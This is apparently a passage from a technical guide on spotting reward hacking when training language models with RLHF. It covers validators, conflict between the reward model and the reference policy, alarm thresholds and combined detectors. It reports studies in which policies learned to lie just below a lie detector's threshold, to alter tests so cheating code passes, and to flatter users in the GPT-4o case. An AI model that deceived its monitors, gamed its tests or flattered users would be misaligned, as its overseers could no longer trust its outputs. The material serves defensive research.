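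The effect is stronger when the validator accepts or rejects individual answers. Suppose 2% of the policy's answers are bad but score well on the training model, and one in ten of these also scores well on the validator. If the policy must retry whenever the validator's score is low, the share of bad answers usefully falls from 2% to about 0.2%, but all the bad answers that remain score well on both models. If the developer then trains the policy on the accepted answers, the policy learns from these bad answers, and neither score nor the gap between them will reveal the problem.

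Reverting to an earlier policy whenever the validator raises an alarm has the same effect, but more slowly. Each decision passes a little information about the validator into the choice of policy, much as repeated tuning on a validation set eventually overfits to it. A validator can also become less reliable without any such decision. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, training a model against a language-model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less reliable, and training against the probe sometimes did the same to the monitor.

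A developer can keep validators reliable for longer by training several and limiting how each is used. The developer might use one to choose between versions of the policy during the run, and save another to score the finished policy once. If the saved validator shows a much smaller gain than the regularly used one, the regularly used one is no longer reliable. This comparison works only if the two validators differ in more than their random seed, since otherwise they will mostly share the same errors.

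### Conflict between the reward model and the reference policy

The reference policy contains information about answers too, because it gives a high probability to the answers it considers normal. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look for answers on which the reward model and this policy disagree strongly. Scores and log-probabilities have different scales, so they first standardize both over a sample of answers to the same prompt, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The conflict for an answer is then

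conflict = |standardized score − standardized log-probability|

The earlier four answers about rent control can illustrate this, with log-probabilities added.

| Answer | Panel's rating | Reward model's score | Log-probability | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | −200 | 0.9 |
| B | 40 | 40 | −205 | 1.0 |
| C | 35 | 35 | −210 | 1.2 |
| D | 20 | 55 | −225 | 3.1 |

The reward model wrongly ranks D first, and D has by far the highest conflict. But the conflict calculation doesn't use the panel's ratings. If the panel had rated D at 90 because it contained a compromise that the reference policy rarely produced, the conflict would still be 3.1.

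A second measure covers all the answers to a prompt. It is the number of pairs that the reward model and the policy put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Liu and colleagues call it the Kendall-Tau distance, though a higher value means more agreement, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. For the four answers it is (3 − 3)/6, or 0, because the two models put A, B and C in the same order but reverse the order of D and each of the other three.

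Liu and colleagues give two reasons why a reward model and a policy may conflict. The reward model may have learned something that the policy has not, in which case training on its score improves the policy. Or one or both models may have learned too little about the subject. In one of their examples, a reward model trained to recognize other kinds of harm gave a high score to advice on how to hide toxic chemical dumping. In another, it correctly gave a low score to advice on human trafficking to which the policy assigned a high probability. Both answers had high conflict, and Liu and colleagues recommend sending all such cases to people because the two kinds of conflict are hard to tell apart.

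They tested this with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model, trained on mostly different categories of harm. They sampled eight answers per prompt from the policy and selected the prompts with high average conflict and low agreement. They then obtained labels for those answers and retrained the reward model on them before optimizing the policy. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen answers. They repeated the experiment on helpfulness, with a policy and a reward model trained on mostly separate parts of one dataset. The table gives the policy's average score from a gold model in the runs with the strictest conflict threshold. On the safety scale, lower is better.

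| Task | No new labels | Random answers labelled | High-conflict answers labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is better) | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Labelling high-conflict answers helped more than labelling random ones at every threshold tested. Ensemble disagreement did less well when Gleave and Irving, and later Afrin and Shihab, used it to choose what to label or train on. But the starting conditions were favourable here, at least for safety, because the reward model's training data had gaps that the policy partly covered.

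Liu and colleagues also conclude that the most extreme conflicts are the most valuable, because results improved as they raised the threshold and selected fewer answers. But they shrank the random samples to match, and the safety results for those improved too, from 2.27 to −0.64. Raising the threshold does not add conflict to a random sample, so something else about the smaller samples, or chance, must explain part of the trend.

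No people took part in the experiment. In the runs shown here, a gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. Labels from GPT-4o led to similar gold scores, −3.53 for safety and 3.31 for helpfulness. The experiment tested whether labels were collected where they were useful, so it provides no precision or recall for using conflict to detect drift.

Calculating the conflict requires no new verdicts, and a developer could do it before training to find subjects on which the reward model might mislead the policy. The conflict is harder to interpret during training. It is defined by high scores for answers that the reference policy would rarely have written, and successful optimization produces such answers, so conflict should rise in good runs as well as bad ones. The log-probability of a whole answer is also the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities and usually falls as the answer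 gets longer, so any reward model that gives detailed answers higher scores will appear to conflict with the policy.

Conflict between the reward model and the reference policy cannot expose a fault they share. An answer that is likely under the policy and gets a high score from the reward model produces little conflict even if it is false, like the invented details in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues assume a strong starting policy and treat agreement as low-risk.

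### Searching for bad answers that score well

Training a policy is a search for high-scoring answers, and it will eventually find the reward model's worst errors if the policy can produce the answers that trigger them. A developer can run a more intensive search on a small set of prompts and inspect the results before the policy learns from them.

Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that the reward model badly overrates. A best-of-16 trial on 500 prompts samples 8,000 answers and has a 55% chance of including the phrase at least once. Sampling 1,000 answers per prompt gives 500,000 answers, about 50 of which contain the phrase, and those 50 will rank at the top for their prompts. At 0.03 seconds per answer, the speed of the small model that Zhu and colleagues trained, scoring them all would take about four hours. The developer can then read the highest-scoring answers, starting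 with those that a validator scores much lower or that are furthest from the reference answers.

Best-of-n finds only answers that the reference policy might write. To search beyond those, the developer can train a policy briefly without a KL penalty, or have a language model repeatedly edit an answer to raise its score without improving the substance. These wider searches find more faults, but some will involve text that the real policy would never produce, and fixing those may not help.

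In 2019 Reddy and colleagues used a related idea to train reward models on simulated tasks. Their system synthesized hypothetical behaviour, including behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and a person judged it before any agent acted that way. A developer with a panel could use this method to get more from each new verdict, but it would still need new verdicts. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, from 2025, automates the search in the language-model setting by training a policy to write poor answers that a reward model scores highly. It then adds those answers to the reward model's training data.

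Without the panel, someone or something else has to recognize bad answers. A developer can recognize gibberish, endless repetition or an answer that ignores the question, but may not be able to tell when a fluent answer gives tenants' interests slightly less weight than the panel would have. Another reward model can judge answers automatically, but the search will then miss any bad answer that both models score highly.

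An unsuccessful search is also only weak evidence that no fault exists. If a developer reads 300 of the highest-scoring answers and finds no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the answers this search produces are bad. Reinforcement learning searches differently and for longer, so that figure doesn't apply to it. Retraining the reward model on the faults already found also changes its scores on other answers, so the developer has to repeat the search.

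### Training another policy on the same reward model

A reward model can work for one policy and fail for the next, as happened in some Atari games when Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents against frozen reward models. Each reward model had been trained on the behaviour of one agent as that agent changed. A new agent behaved differently on the way to a high score and met situations that nobody had labelled.

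*On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) argues for routinely testing a learned reward by using it to train a new policy from scratch. Researchers had mostly judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it, which can hide the reward's failure to train a new one. In small simulated environments, the severity of these failures depended on the reward model's design and the behaviour in its training data.

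For a language model, the developer would freeze the reward model and train several new policies from the reference policy, using different seeds, learning rates and KL penalties and training at least one policy for longer than planned. They would then compare the new policies' answers. If two policies reach the same average score, one by writing long lists and the other by flattering the reader, the reward model is giving high scores for reasons that have little to do with rent control. This comparison can reveal a fault nobody had listed in advance, if the developer recognizes it when reading the answers.

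Without a game score, a developer can see only that each new policy's reward score rises, and has to judge the answers by reading them, editing them or using a validator. Each of these checks misses different kinds of errors. If every new policy learns to misstate the law in the same plausible way, their answers will match and the test will look like a success.

Whether a fault appears also depends on chance, as it did in the *SimHack* runs. If a fault appears in 30% of runs, there is a 34% chance that it appears in none of three runs with new policies, and it takes nine runs to bring that chance below 5%. Nine full training runs are expensive, so a developer might use a smaller policy for most of them. But Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found faults in their traffic simulation that appeared only above a certain policy size, and training more small policies would not have revealed them.

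## Setting thresholds, combining signals and acting on an alarm

A developer may be tracking disagreement, distance from the reference answers, KL distance and a validator's score at every checkpoint. All of these change during training because the policy changes. The developer should decide before the run starts how large a change should stop it, because a rising curve is easy to explain away once the reward model's score looks good.

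### A threshold from the reference policy

A developer can sample any number of answers from the reference policy without new human verdicts, and so can measure how much a signal varies when nothing has changed.

1. Choose one number to calculate at each check, such as the average disagreement over answers to 200 held-out prompts.
2. Have the reference policy answer each prompt 20 times.
3. Build 1,000 batches by drawing one of the 20 answers to each prompt at random, and calculate the number for each batch.
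4. Use the tenth largest of the 1,000 values as the threshold.

An unchanged policy would exceed this threshold at about 1% of checks.

Setting a threshold for single answers can take many reference answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, had about 300 examples to set a lie detector's threshold. Even a threshold that gave no false alarms on those examples caught 50% to 60% of the lies, and they would have needed thousands of examples to set a stricter one. Zero false alarms in 300 examples is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1%.

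The threshold limits false alarms only for a policy that has not changed. A policy that has improved will also eventually exceed the threshold, at least for novelty and KL distance. If the panel approved a trained version of the policy in an earlier project, the developer can use that version's answers as the baseline, and the threshold will then allow for some harmless change. Neither baseline measures how many bad answers the detector misses.

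### Checking many times

A 1% chance of a false alarm at each check adds up over a run. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%.

| Number of checks | Chance of a false alarm at 1% per check | Rate per check that keeps the total below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 0.25% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.05% |

The last column is 5% divided by the number of checks (the Bonferroni correction). Each detector's checks count separately, so running five detectors 20 times each makes 100 checks.

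The correction is stricter than necessary when detectors tend to raise false alarms together, for example because they all react to long answers. A developer can avoid this by simulating 1,000 runs in which nothing changes, each made of 20 batches of reference answers. For each run, they record the most extreme reading of any detector at any check, in standard deviations from that detector's usual value. Using the 50th largest of these extremes as the alarm threshold gives a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however the detectors are related.

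Another option is to act only when a detector exceeds its threshold at two checks in a row. With 20 independent checks and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, an unchanged policy triggers this rule in about 4% of runs. The threshold is much lower than the one for a 0.25% false-alarm rate per check, so the rule is more sensitive to a small, lasting change. However, it delays action by one interval, which matters if the turning point is only 40 steps away.

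### When bad answers are rare

Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are bad, and a detector flags 80% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones. Among 10,000 answers, 100 are bad and the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 good answers. Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

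A single flag from this detector is weak evidence that an answer is bad, but the number of flags can reveal a change in the policy. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the detector should raise about 58 flags, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the share of bad answers rises to 5%, it should raise about 88, which is hard to explain by chance.

But harmless changes in the policy's answers can produce the same count. If the policy starts writing longer answers and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8%, the detector will raise about 87 flags even with no increase in bad answers. A developer therefore has to read some of the flagged answers, or test them another way, before concluding that the policy has become worse.

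### Combining signals that fail differently

A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Both detectors would then flag the same 64 of the 100 bad answers and about 25 of the 9,900 good ones, so 72% of the answers flagged by both would be bad. If the second detector repeated all of the first one's false alarms, only 11% would be bad. It is therefore better to pair detectors that use different evidence, such as an edit test and a distance measure, than two versions of one method.

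*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined detectors of cheating on programming problems, where a language model may alter a test instead of fixing its code. It standardized four scores, three from the model's internal states and one from simple features of the finished files, and added them with equal weights. When the model could edit the tests, the file features did better than the best internal-state score, with an AUROC of 0.991 against 0.981. When it could not, they did worse, at 0.973 against 0.997. The sum did better than either in both cases, at 0.996 and 0.999.

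The sum caught 99% of the cheating at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But if only 1% of solutions involved cheating, half of its flags would be false alarms. Jiang and colleagues also trained their detectors on 133,009 labelled attempts, far more than a panel could provide. Cheating on a test is also easier to define than a slanted answer about rent control.

Adding signals together works best for faults that affect several of them slightly. Suppose a developer tracks five uncorrelated signals and sets the alarm at 2.33 standard deviations above normal, which gives 1% false alarms. If each signal is 1.5 standard deviations above normal, none raises an alarm alone, but their sum is 3.4 of its own standard deviations above normal. If one signal is at 4 and the others are normal, the sum is only at 1.8, so an alarm on the sum misses a fault that is obvious in one signal. The developer could use both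 kinds of alarm and divide the permitted false alarms between them. The developer should measure the sum's standard deviation on reference answers, because it is larger when the signals tend to rise together. If every pair of signals has a correlation of 0.5, five readings of 1.5 put the sum at 1.9, which is too low to raise the alarm.

A single sum also doesn't show which signals changed. The table below gives likely explanations for some common patterns. These explanations follow from how each method works, but no experiment has tested the table as a protocol.

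| Reading | What it suggests | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Score up, disagreement flat, novelty flat | A fault that the reference policy already had and every reward model overrates | The answers have simply improved |
| Score up, disagreement flat, novelty up | All the reward models are extrapolating in the same direction | A new kind of answer that the panel would like |
| Score up, disagreement up, novelty up | The policy has moved beyond what the old verdicts cover | A good answer unlike any that the panel compared |
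| Score up, disagreement up, novelty flat | The policy favours answers that only some members overrate | The policy has taken clearer positions on divisive questions |
| Score up, validator flat | The policy is exploiting errors of the training reward model | The validator is too weak to tell good answers from better ones |
| Score up, edits attribute most of the rise to format | The policy has learned a shortcut | The new format really is easier to read |
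| Score flat, KL distance up | Training is changing the policy to no purpose | Harmless changes of wording |
| Score up, disagreement down | The reward models' errors have become more alike | The new answers are clearly better, so the models agree |

The first row is the most troubling because a healthy run looks the same as one with a fully shared fault. A developer should therefore plan an outside check even for a run that never raises an alarm.

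### When a detector becomes part of the reward

If a developer subtracts a working detector's output from the training score, as uncertainty-weighted scoring does with disagreement, the policy is optimized against the detector as well as the reward model. The policy can then raise its reward by avoiding the fault or by finding versions of the fault that the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave measured which of these happens. They built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a lie detector on 5% of it. Simulated labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but a detected lie only 5% of the time. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train the policy against it.

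When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the policy lied in more than 85% of its answers and almost always escaped detection. When it caught 95%, one policy lied in only 8% of its answers. A strong KL penalty also kept the policy mostly honest when the detector caught about 70% of lies. Policies that learned from fixed pairs of answers, rather than from answers they sampled themselves, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a policy that samples its own answers learns directly which ones fool the detector.

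Most of the evasive policy's lies scored just below the detector's threshold, but many scored well above the usual range for honest answers. A developer would have seen this in the full distribution of detector scores, but not in the number of alarms. The experiment used one dataset and no human labellers, so the 70% boundary may differ in other settings.

Jiang and colleagues found that the effect of penalising cheating depends on what the detector measures. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of their policy's passing solutions involved cheating. Strong penalties from detectors that read internal states lowered this to between 1% and 5%. When they used a detector based on word frequencies instead, its AUROC on the policy's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240, so it usually scored cheating as more honest than honest work. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training.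 An internal-state detector that was not used in that run still flagged 96% of the cheating.

A penalty can also fail because it is too small. A passing solution earned 1 point, minus the penalty weight times the detector's score, which ran from 0 to 1. With a weight of 0.5, a cheat with a detector score of 1 still earned 0.5 points, more than an honest failure. The cheating share was 81%, about the same as with no penalty. These runs lasted 120 to 360 steps and used one 8-billion-parameter model, so they do not show that an internal-state detector would keep working through longer training.

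The most common penalty of this kind is disagreement within an ensemble. Coste and colleagues had good results with it, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found a less consistent benefit. The table gives each policy's win rate against human-written answers, according to the gold model.

| Task and policy | No disagreement penalty | Disagreement penalty |
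|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 26.9% | 38.3% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 3B | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The penalty made all four summarizing policies worse and both chatbot policies better. Each ensemble had three reward models, kept small so that their total size matched that of the single reward model. Four of the six penalty results come from a single run. Using larger reward models did not fix the worst case.

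The same paper proposes an alternative that needs only one reward model. For each answer, this method estimates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move the answer's score to the other side of its group's average. The estimate is the gap between the answer's score and the average score, divided by the distance between the answer's internal representation and the group's average representation. If two answers both score 0.5 points above average, and their distances are 1 and 5, the estimates are 0.5 and 0.1, so the second lead is more fragile. Training gives fragile leads less weight and reverses the most fragile ones.

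In the smallest summarizing case, this raised the win rate from 21% to 60%. In another, it made almost no difference (66.0% against 66.9%), and when the KL penalty was very weak, quality collapsed either way. The team chose every method's settings using the gold model's win rate, which a developer without new verdicts could not do.

Extra caution does not always make training safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a case in which keeping a policy closer to its reference during training on fixed data did not make later reinforcement learning safer, contrary to the usual assumption. Retraining the evaluator along with the policy may not help either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that the two can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots. With either approach, the developer needs to keep at least one detector out of training,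 as with validators.

### Stopping, going back and reweighting

The easiest response to an alarm is to pause the run and repeat the check on answers to new prompts. If the alarm persists, the developer can end training and keep the current policy. Stopping early gives up any improvement that better training would have brought. In one summarizing run in *Mitigating Reward Hacking*, the gold score peaked at a KL distance of about 100 and then fell. Stopping at the peak would have kept that score, but the policy trained with the fragility weights finished with a higher one.

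An alarm usually comes some time after the fault has started to spread, so the next response is to return to a checkpoint from before the signal began to rise, which may be several checks before the alarm. Saving checkpoints requires only storage. But if training resumes with the same reward model and settings, the same fault will probably appear again, so the developer also has to change something, such as the strength of the KL penalty.

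The developer can also retrain the reward model on the old verdicts, giving more weight to pairs that resemble what the policy writes now. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without new labels or new answers. Each pair's weight is

weight = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (reference probability of A × reference probability of B)

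If answer A has become four times as likely and B half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 2, so a training penalty of 0.31 counts as 0.62. The reason for weighting is that no reward model fits people's preferences perfectly. Training on the reference policy's answers finds the best fit for those answers, and even with unlimited verdicts on them, it would not be the best fit for the current policy's answers.

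Exact weights would waste most of a panel's work. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 pairs have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 0.1. The effective number of examples, usually calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then about 36, too few to train a reward model. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 1,000 into 1.007.

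In a summarization experiment, the reward model was retrained twice during the run and a gold model judged the results. The policy's win rate against reference summaries was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training, averaged over three seeds. It is unclear how much the weights contributed, because at each retraining the method also starts to measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the change of KL reference alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. Less flattened weights did not clearly do better. The method's advantage over ordinary training is well supported, but the evidence that reweighting causes it is weak.

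Reweighting also cannot supply information that the old verdicts lack. If the panel never compared an answer that misstated housing law, the reward model will not learn how the panel would judge one, whatever weights are used. The method also requires the reference policy's probability for every answer in the old pairs, which a developer may not have if other models wrote those answers.

### Buying a few judgements

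If doubt remains, the developer can ask the panel to compare two checkpoints, such as the last one before the alarm and the current one. Both answer the same randomly chosen prompts, and the panel picks the better answer in each pair without knowing which checkpoint wrote which. If the checkpoints are equally good, each should win about half the pairs.

The number of pairs depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Let p be the true share that the better checkpoint would win. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, the number is

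n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For p = 0.6, this is (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or 194 pairs after rounding up from the unrounded values.

| True share won by the better checkpoint | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

With 194 pairs, the checkpoints count as different if one wins at least 112. A split near 97 each does not prove that they are equal, because the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If the panel calls a fifth of the pairs ties and the developer leaves those out, the panel must judge 243 pairs to reach 194 decisions.

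These figures assume one independent verdict per pair. If ten people judge each pair separately, their verdicts will be correlated, because some answers are plainly better. With a correlation of 0.3 between people, the developer needs 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as many verdicts, or about 718 spread over 72 pairs. Checking the running total after every few pairs inflates false alarms, as repeated checks do during training, so it is best to fix the sample size in advance.

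A comparison of this size measures average quality and can easily miss a rare fault. If 1% of answers are bad, a sample of 194 will include about two bad ones. To look for rare faults, the developer can send the panel some answers that a detector has flagged. With the detector from the rare-case example, 50 flagged answers should include about seven bad ones, while 50 random answers have a 39% chance of including any. Ensemble disagreement alone would be a poor way to flag answers, because it misses errors that all the models in the ensemble share.

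### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These signals can fail together, as they did in one OpenAI release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

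Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, automated evaluations and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

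OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, promised to give interactive testing more weight, and planned an optional early testing phase for some releases.

The newsletter Interconnects estimates that such a review covers hundreds of signals, but having many good signals gave little protection. The new reward and the A/B tests both relied on users' immediate reactions, so they were in effect two reward models with a shared error, and flattery could raise both. The failure could occur even though OpenAI was collecting human judgements all along, because it collected quick reactions when it needed to know what people would think of the model's behaviour on reflection.

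One case cannot establish which change caused the damage. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

The case also does not show how far to trust testers' unease in general. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They would be uneasy about 4 faulty updates and 19 sound ones, so only 17% of the updates that worried them would be faulty. A warning that weak would be a good reason to run a specific test or buy 200 comparisons, but a poor reason to cancel an update. These rates are invented, and the real ones cannot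 be worked out from OpenAI's account, which does not report how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well.
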